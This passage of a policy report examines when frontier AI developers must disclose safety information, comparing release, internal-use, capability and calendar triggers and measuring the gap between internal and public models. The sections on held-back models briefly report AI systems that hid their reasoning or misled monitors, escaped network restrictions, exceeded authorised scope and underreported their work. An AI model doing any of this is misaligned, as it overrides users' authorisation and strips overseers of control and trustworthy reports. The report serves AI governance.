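# When Frontier AI Developers Must Disclose: Release, Internal Use and Capability Milestones as Triggers

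## Disclosure triggers and the stages of a model's life

A disclosure trigger is the event or date that starts an AI developer's duty to tell others about a model's safety. The duty may come from a law or the developer's own published promises. It usually concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, built by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The most familiar trigger is public release, when a company launches a model and publishes a report on its tests the same day. But a developer can use a model internally for weeks or months before launch, and outsiders learn little about that period. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, the public and policymakers know little about how companies build, test and safeguard most advanced models, and least of all about the systems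 they use only internally.

### From training run to later modification

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into six stages by the kind of work involved: data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration into a product, deployment, and monitoring with updates. In practice these overlap. Disclosure depends more on who can use the model at a given time, so for this purpose deployment splits into internal use, limited release and general release, while pre-training and post-training can be treated as one stage.

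In pre-training, the developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while the model learns general patterns from enormous quantities of text, images or audio. In post-training, the developer refines this base model with further examples and with rewards for good outputs, testing it until the results meet the developer's specification. Engineers save copies during training, known as checkpoints or snapshots, so a model exists in several versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, gives test results for the final snapshot unless Anthropic notes otherwise. Some of the behaviour it describes comes from earlier snapshots, and some of the risk analysis is based on a "helpful only" version without safeguards.

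Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes tests that differ in speed and realism. The quickest take days and compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the company has already judged safe enough. A "bottleneck" assessment checks whether the model supplies a skill that experts regard as the obstacle to serious harm, such as the laboratory technique a novice would need to make a biological weapon. It can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early results look worrying. The most realistic assessments simulate a long chain of steps, for instance by setting novices a task with and without the model's help, and the Forum doubts that developers can run them on every model. The date a developer learns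 what its model can do therefore depends partly on which tests it runs and when.

Internal use begins when the developer starts using the model for the company's own work, such as writing code or running experiments, rather than only working on the model through training and testing. The boundary between the two is open to dispute. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend. This was the company's first such review before widespread internal use. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not do damage while working on internal systems.

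In a limited release, a developer gives access only to selected outside partners. Developers often treat this as a step towards launch, giving early access to trusted partners or to testers who try to provoke bad behaviour while continuing their own assessments. A model may also never go beyond limited release. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It instead offered access to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restrict the model's use to cybersecurity work.

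General release opens the model to the public, usually through an app or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software call the model). Some developers also publish the weights, the model's numerical parameters, for anyone to download. One model can be at two stages at once. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has added safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

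Developers keep changing their models after release through further fine-tuning and new tools, without repeating the pre-training, so disclosure rules have to specify when a changed model counts as a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a model's life begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later development by the same provider belongs to the same life, whether it happens before or after the model reaches the market. When another company modifies the model, the Commission will generally presume a significant change if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power that went into training the original, according to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge.

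### System cards, frontier safety policies and capability thresholds

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at launch. The one for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages. In it, Anthropic first explains how it made its release decision, then reports whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, how far it could automate AI research, how well it hacks, how often it misbehaves, and how it scores on ordinary benchmarks. Outside groups, including government organisations, ran some of the tests. Anthropic says it had never before published a system card without putting the model on general sale.

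A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the practice to September of that year. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish such policies, four more joined them later, and twelve had published one by December 2025. A typical policy covers how the company will protect the model's weights from theft, what protections a risky model needs before deployment, under what conditions the company would halt, and how often it will test. Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, its ninth version in under three years. Anthropic describes its policy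 as voluntary, but SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, now requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind.

Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. One Anthropic threshold covers AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and to deploy them. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

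Some thresholds are hard to determine from a test score. Anthropic has one for AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. In April 2026 the company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Whether a model has crossed the threshold is therefore a judgement that people at the company make and record on a particular day. Companies also devised these thresholds to decide on safeguards, so the wording may not suit a duty to disclose.

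### The four parts of a disclosure rule

A disclosure rule must first define which developers it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that legislators often do this with thresholds, such as the amount of computing power used in training or the number of users. These thresholds determine which companies or models are regulated, but not when a covered company must disclose information.

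Once a rule covers a company, its drafters still have four choices to make. The first is the trigger, which starts the duty to disclose. The second is the deadline. The rule can require disclosure before or at the event, or allow a fixed lag, a set maximum time between an event inside the company and disclosure. The third is who receives the disclosure: everyone, a government office, or perhaps an outside reviewer bound by confidentiality. The fourth is what the developer must disclose, from a bare notice that a model exists to a full account of its tests.

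SB 53 contains two duties that differ on all four points, and METR quotes both.

| | Transparency report | Summary of internal-use risk |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | The calendar: every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| How long the developer has | No time: before or together with deployment | Until the next date on the schedule |
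| Who is told | The public | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| What must be said | Summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models |

An early trigger does not require wide publication, because when to disclose and to whom are separate choices. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that a company could state publicly whether its data-centre security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell only its home government what security level it has reached and the measures it uses. Belfield also lists things a developer could disclose before training begins, including the expected start and end dates, the computing power it plans to use and the capability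 level it expects. Belfield argues that the developer will already have this information, because nobody starts such an expensive training run without planning it, though companies may regard much of it as commercially sensitive.

### Four families of trigger

Most triggers, in law and in company policy, fall into four families.

- A release trigger starts the duty when a developer makes a model available outside the company. Amazon's policy is an ordinary example: the company publishes information about its safety evaluations in connection with a model's launch.
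- An internal-use trigger starts the duty when a company begins using a model for its own work, whether or not anyone outside ever gets access.
- A capability trigger starts the duty when a developer finds that a model has reached a defined level of ability, released or not. Google DeepMind's policy has a cautious version, under which the company aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.
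- A calendar trigger makes a periodic report due at regular intervals, whatever the company has or has not released in the meantime.

Actual rules often mix these triggers. Anthropic's policy commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, which is a calendar trigger. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the report covers internally used models only when Anthropic judges that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Release is also a trigger. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. California's summary of internal-use risk is another hybrid, since it covers internal use but is due on a schedule.

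A few duties start earlier than any of these. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission when it is developing a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the Act's category for models with the most serious potential for harm.

### Model M

The families are easier to compare on a single timeline. Model M is a hypothetical frontier model whose developer counts days from the start of internal use.

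| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company's own staff begin using Model M for real work |
| 20 | The company records that Model M has reached a capability threshold in its frontier safety policy |
| 45 | Forty partner organisations get access |
| 120 | The public gets access |

Suppose every rule requires the developer to disclose immediately, to the same people and with the same content. Moving the trigger from public access to the start of internal use then brings the first disclosure forward by 120 days. A capability trigger falls between the two, though its date depends on when the company ran its tests and was ready to record the result. A release trigger may apply when partners get access or 75 days later, when the public does. With a calendar trigger, the wait depends on when the next reporting date falls.

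In the real case of Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the system card when it announced access for partners on 7 April 2026, 42 days after internal use began. A duty triggered only by general release would not have set a deadline for the card, because Anthropic had decided not to release the model generally.

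## The gap between internal and public models

The internal-public gap is how far a company's best internal model is ahead of the best model the public can use. One measurement of it is the 42 days between the start of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview and the model's announcement. The size of the gap matters for the choice of disclosure trigger. If the gap is a few weeks, an earlier trigger makes information public only slightly sooner. If it is many months, a system card published at launch describes abilities the company has had for a long time and may already have surpassed.

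### Measuring the gap in time and in ability

The gap in time is how long ago the company first had a model as good as the best one the public can use today. The gap in ability is the difference or ratio between the scores of the company's best model and the best public model on the same test. Companies seldom publish the dates or test scores of unreleased models, which are needed to measure these gaps.

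On the day the hypothetical Model M is released to the public, the gap in time is 120 days, as long as no rival has already released something as good. The gap then grows by a day each day until someone releases a stronger model. Even then, it does not fall to zero if the company is already using a successor. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and its staff began using Mythos Preview 19 days later. A single measurement therefore partly reflects how recently companies released a model, so anyone looking for a trend has to compare measurements from the same point in the release cycle.

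A developer's internal model can also be compared with a competitor's public model. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in mid-November 2026 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62. An internal OpenAI model that scored 64 would beat every model OpenAI sells but trail one the public can already use.

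*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes "unreleased models" from internally deployed models, which do privileged tasks inside a lab whether or not the public can also use them. Only unreleased models create a gap between internal and public models. A company could therefore create considerable risks from internal use without any gap, by giving a model already on sale wide powers over the company's own systems.

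Whether giving partners access to a model closes the gap depends on how the gap is defined. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes blog post from about June 2026, does not count limited release as public, on the guess that it misses most of the benefits of opening a model to everyone. This report also excludes limited release, though a disclosure rule could reasonably treat partners differently.

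There is a separate lag, often put at a similar length, between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, from the research group Epoch AI, finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. That is 8 points on Epoch AI's index of combined benchmark results (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), or roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The comparison covers only models that outsiders can use. Epoch AI warns that companies do not always release their most capable models, so its figure probably understates how far open-weight models are behind the real frontier. If the best public model is four months behind the best internal one, and open-weight models are four months behind the best public one, then open-weight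 models are about eight months behind the internal frontier.

### Converting months into ability

How large a difference in ability a gap in months represents depends on how fast models are improving. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

Suppose the time horizon of a company's best internal model doubles every D months. Over L months it doubles L/D times, which multiplies it by 2^(L/D). If the best public model matches what the company had L months ago, the internal model is ahead of it today by that factor:

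internal time horizon ÷ public time horizon = 2^(L/D)

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, an internal model four months ahead of the public one can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long (2^(4/7)). If it doubles every four months, the internal model can handle tasks twice as long.

| Gap in time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
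|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

The seven-month figure is METR's older estimate, which *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, August 2025) still used. Estimates from 2026 are shorter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days over the whole series since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months.

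Four months is thus a reasonable but rough central value for the doubling time. The choice of starting year alone changes METR's estimate by a factor of two. In March 2026 METR also corrected a problem in its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the 89-day figure looks too short. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring, so any doubling time for the models of autumn 2026 is an extrapolation.

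Mythos Preview allows one direct comparison between an internal and a public model. METR evaluated an early version in March 2026, while the model was still internal, and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, reached about 12 hours. The ratio between the two is at least 1.3, but METR's tasks were too short to measure how much higher it was.

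The formula also needs the pace of improvement inside the company, whereas published doubling times come mainly from released models. Using the published figures assumes that the gap is constant, so that the public curve is the internal curve shifted by L months. If the gap grows by g months every month, the public curve advances at only 1 − g times the speed of the internal one, and the doubling time that outsiders see becomes D/(1 − g). For example, if internal time horizons double every four months and the gap grows by one month in every four, public time horizons double only every five and a third months. Outsiders could easily mistake this for a slowdown in research.

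### Dated cases

Companies rarely publish the date they began using a model internally. Most of the start dates in the following table are the earliest public sign that a model existed, so the true wait is at least as long as the one shown. The release dates for OpenAI's older models come from Epoch AI. The dates on which outside testers began work come from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the results.

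| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | What the public got | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when OpenAI began recruiting outside testers | General release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI o3 | 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it | General release, 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025, when METR received a version | General release, 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days |
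| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | By August 2025 | Nothing at that date | Months, on the forecast of the time |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, start of internal use | Claude Fable 5, a later model of the same class, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026, when the testing group SecureBio began work | General release, 23 April 2026 | At least 21 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | No release; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November 2026 | Never released |
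| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September 2026 | Manuscripts only, 6 October 2026 | Still unreleased on 24 November |

A company's internal models can be ahead of its public ones in one skill but not in others. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it held back a different model that had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Delaney and Acharya wrote on 28 August that the public would not get that model for months. Its lead was in mathematics, so the delay should not be treated as a general lead over GPT-5.

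Mythos Preview has the best-documented timeline of any model here. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, counts at least six weeks of internal availability before the announcement on 7 April 2026. OpenAI released a rival model, GPT-5.5, only 16 days later, according to Natural 20's *I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow* (2026). Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June, according to Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*, and Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September.

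The Mythos gap was 42 days if measured to partner access and 105 days if measured to Anthropic's launch of a model of the same class for general use. For some skills it was longer, because Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. It dropped a release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026). On 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and its API (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI has not said how the two models compare in ability, so the 50 days between the Reuters report and the launch don't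 measure how far its internal models were ahead of its public ones.

Even the launch date of GPT-6.2 Astra may be too late as a trigger for disclosure. Kiến Thức describes a screenshot of one user's Codex statistics for 26 October to 1 November, in which 19.8% of requests went to "gpt-6.2-astra" although the menu offered only GPT-6 Astra. Observers guessed that OpenAI was quietly trying the new model on some customers. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and a screenshot is weak evidence. If the guess was right, some of the public was using the model at least 16 days before its release, perhaps without knowing.

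Outsiders know two unreleased models mainly through their mathematical results. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, in Axios) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with an unreleased research version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. These results show outsiders that an internal model is strong at mathematics, but not when the company first had the model or how it performs in other areas.

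### Why companies hold models back

Companies most often cite safety as their reason for holding models back. Safety concerns led to the restricted access to Mythos Preview and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mills cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, many of whom doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. According to these sources, the models have become hard to contain in tests, and some hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it. Staff are debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use, and some want to stop training new ones.

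A safety hold widens the gap if it delays only the release, because internal work continues. If the company also stops training, public models can catch up. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past its network restrictions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow more security work, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

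Governments can also impose the delay. AI Futures Notes lists two American cases from the first half of 2026: export controls that delayed deployment of Claude Fable, and a restriction that kept GPT-5.6 from public deployment. The post does not date either measure or explain its legal basis. It was written about two weeks after Fable 5 launched on 9 June, so the controls could have come before the launch or cut access afterwards. If they came afterwards, the 105 days in the table would be too short. The post suggests that the controls may also have delayed internal use of Fable, which would shrink their effect on the gap. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* introduced the GPT-5.6 models through a limited preview, with general availability planned "in the coming weeks". AI Futures Notes also raises the concern that legal duties tied to release lengthen the delay.

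A company may also keep a very large model internal because it is too expensive to run for millions of customers. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large base model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs. Selling access to the large model would let competitors distill it too. In that case the public would never get the strongest model, even if nobody thought it was dangerous.

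The remaining reason is competitive. A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its developer if rivals cannot use it. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected them to release such models. Delaney and Acharya also argue that developers have an incentive to keep these models internal, and expect it to grow as models get better at research. They give a modest example, an internal coding assistant that Google's engineers use and that was trained on the company's own data. This is mostly a prediction so far, and in none of the table's cases has a company given research advantage as its reason.

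Commercial pressure, however, pushes developers to release models sooner. Interviewees also mentioned the cost of leaving a capable model unsold, leaks by staff and a culture of boasting about new abilities. Recent releases show how strong the pressure is. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within weeks, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on the Artificial Analysis index at a lower launch price. OpenAI responded 75 days after its launch with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored higher and cost 20% less per unit of text. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will shorten the gap by putting profit ahead of safety.

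Commercial pressure pushes companies to release a better product than their rivals, but not necessarily their best model. A company can satisfy its customers by selling a new distilled model every two months while keeping the original internal. Frequent launches are therefore good evidence that public models are improving, but much weaker evidence that they are close to the best internal ones.

### Evidence on whether the gap is widening

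Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025 that the gap "could widen", and by late 2026 many people in the industry thought it had. A proper test would need the date internal use began, the release date and a score on a common test for each successive model. No public series with this information appears to exist. Epoch AI's index covers models with enough public benchmark results. Its table lists one unreleased Google DeepMind system, the AI co-mathematician of May 2026, but without an index score. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* systematically covers late or missing releases in particular regions, but a model released nowhere would not show up as a delay.

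Dates for outside testing go back furthest, and they suggest that the gap has not widened steadily. OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, and testing of GPT-4o started about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. METR received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before launch, SecureBio started testing GPT-5.5 three weeks before, and the testing group Apollo Research got its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 only 12 days before. But these dates show when outsiders got access, and companies may be bringing testers in later. A list of testing periods would not have revealed that Mythos Preview had been in internal use for six weeks when Anthropic announced it. miclchen also cautions that many models have no published testing dates and that the list may not be representative.

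The waits in the table lead to a similar answer when measured in time, but an ambiguous one when measured in ability. The longest completed wait is GPT-4's, at seven months. Horizons were doubling every seven months in that era, so the wait corresponds to a factor of 2. The 105 days from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 are about half as long, but they correspond to a factor of 1.8 if horizons double every four months and 2.3 if they double every 89 days. The gap in ability could therefore be smaller or larger than GPT-4's, depending on the doubling time.

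The public trend is an indirect check on whether the gap has widened. A widening gap slows the improvement that outsiders can see, but METR's figures, which mostly cover public models, show faster improvement after 2024. Either the gap did not widen much in that period or internal progress accelerated even more. The trend provides no evidence about the second half of 2026, when most claims of widening begin.

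The best numbers for that period come from OpenAI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal log-perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text it has not trained on. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or part of one), so lower is better. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a huge leap to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

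This chart is unusual in putting a company's public and internal models on one scale, but it gives only one company's view of one stage of development. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki concedes that the measure misses advances outside pre-training, including the step-by-step reasoning that made recent models much more capable, and that labs using different data are hard to compare. No other lab has published figures. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to using a small sample. To show that the gap has widened, the chart would also need to include how far ahead internal models were at earlier dates.

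Two details of Pachocki's account still matter for disclosure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's curve steepened sharply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation. If that is right, a lag of the same number of months now means a larger difference in ability. New skills also appeared abruptly. After an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, OpenAI's systems began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another, and Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68. An internal model can therefore have a skill that no public model has, even when the numerical gap between them is small.

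Mills's sources make the strongest claim, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources are numerous and close to the work, but the article gives no scores or dates for the comparison, and unwire.hk's account draws on Mills's article, so it is not independent confirmation. The timing lends the claim some weight. The article appeared on 24 November, a week after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, when OpenAI's gap should have been near its smallest. If the sources were describing that week's models, OpenAI had released something well short of its best. Some of these internal models may never be released, as is apparently the case with GPT-6.1 Astra. An average of completed waits for release would leave such models out and understate the gap, and the error would grow with every model that a company decides not to release.

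## Release as the trigger

Companies still publish most of their safety information about frontier models at launch. They began doing so voluntarily, then wrote the practice into public pledges and their own policies, and California's SB 53 has since made part of it law.

### How system cards came to accompany launches

In July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies signed commitments at a White House meeting to publish a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than the state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025) write in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that these reports should contain safety evaluations (including tests for dangerous capabilities), limits on appropriate use, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

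Later pledges were looser about timing. Under the G7's October 2023 code of conduct, companies agreed to report their systems' capabilities and limitations publicly. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, they promised to be open about their safety evaluations, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would still give their home governments the details they could not publish. In the passages Nolan and Kahn quote, only the White House pledge ties reporting to an event, and it sets no deadline. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, some people think that pledge allows a company to publish its report after launch.

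Company policies also used release as the trigger. OpenAI's first frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, defined deployment as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact", which excludes internal use. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), commits the company to releasing its results "to facilitate public awareness of the state of frontier AI capabilities for major deployments". OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations, its reasons for deploying the model and, for a model beyond the High threshold, its safeguards. It may redact or summarise these to protect intellectual property or safety. When it announced this version, OpenAI said it would publish its findings "with each frontier model release".

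OpenAI does not define a "major deployment". The framework's testing rules are broader than its publication rule because they also cover significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if these substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI could therefore test such an agent and give the results to its Safety Advisory Group without any clear obligation to publish them. The wording may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

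In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a legal duty to disclose at launch, which a state, a country or an international body could adopt. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argued that without such a duty, developers could withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful. The duty would cover only the largest developers, with example cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. These companies would also have to keep their safety policies on a public website and certify that they follow them, whether or not they were launching anything.

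Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require a company to publish a system card when it deploys a new model or adds "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one. The card would summarise the company's tests, their results and the safeguards its policy requires. The company could redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but would have to identify and justify each omission. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but the company would first have 30 days to correct them.

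### The case for using the launch date

A launch is public and dated, so anyone can check whether a model card exists on that day without seeing the company's records. Outsiders usually can't make the same check for the day staff began using a model or the day a test result crossed a threshold.

Users also need the information at launch so they can weigh a model's risks before choosing it. People who could be harmed by customers' misuse of the model become exposed when those customers get access. But some people need to know sooner, such as biosecurity officials preparing defences. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public deserves disclosure closer to the time a company notices a new capability.

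The third advantage is that a pre-release review process already exists. Before OpenAI deploys a covered model, its staff run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. A model that reaches the High level also needs a Safeguards Report. The company has therefore already gathered much of a system card's content for its own deployment decision.

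A card published on a known date also gives critics evidence. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity and that OpenAI had deployed it without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had released with the model. However, the framework requires these safeguards for large-scale internal use, so any breach could have begun before the launch, when outsiders had no report to examine.

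A card's usefulness for accountability also depends on the promises it can be checked against. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its word. Changing the disclosure trigger would not solve that problem.

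### Hard cases

#### Limited release and models that never launch

Access for selected partners counts as deployment under OpenAI's original definition because it has an external impact. It is less clear whether access for a few dozen organisations is a "major" deployment under the 2025 framework. Anthropic's proposal does not define deployment. A company that read "deployment" as general availability could publish nothing while partners were using the model.

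A release trigger never takes effect if the company never releases the model. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra became public through The Wall Street Journal and a statement by Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that, besides the problem with its authorised scope, the model fell short in telling users what work it had done, although it was less prone to "laziness" than earlier models. Her statement was informative, but OpenAI chose how much to disclose, and a duty tied to release would not have required it to publish any test results.

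#### Preview and experimental labels

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a system card. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) introduced it as part of Google's "most intelligent AI model" and as "an experimental version". In *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noted the missing system card and remarked that the release was rather widespread for a model labelled experimental.

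On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the launch. The card was six pages long, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). By then Google was calling the model a "preview", while also making it widely available to college students in the United States. The company denied that it had broken its commitments. It said it would publish a detailed technical report when the final version became generally available, and one such report per model family.

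Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two possible explanations. Google might not have finished testing its most powerful model before releasing it, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until all users had access. Under such a policy, a company could postpone disclosure by continuing to call a widely used product a "preview".

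In May Google (2025) updated the card to cover both the experimental version from March and a newer preview. A longer report appeared in late June. In August Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Fortune and Google were counting from different launches, since Fortune describes the June report as coming months after the full release, whereas Google had promised only that it would follow general availability.

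Google appears to have published model cards more regularly since then. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists at least a dozen cards dated between November 2025 and August 2026. Some cover variants such as Gemini 3 Pro Image separately, although Bankston had worried that one report per family might leave modified models without their own results. The page gives the date of each card's latest update, so it doesn't show that every card was ready on launch day.

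A disclosure rule could depend on how many people outside the company can use the model, whatever the product is called. Drafters would have to pick a number, but the company could no longer set the disclosure date by renaming the product.

#### Silent updates

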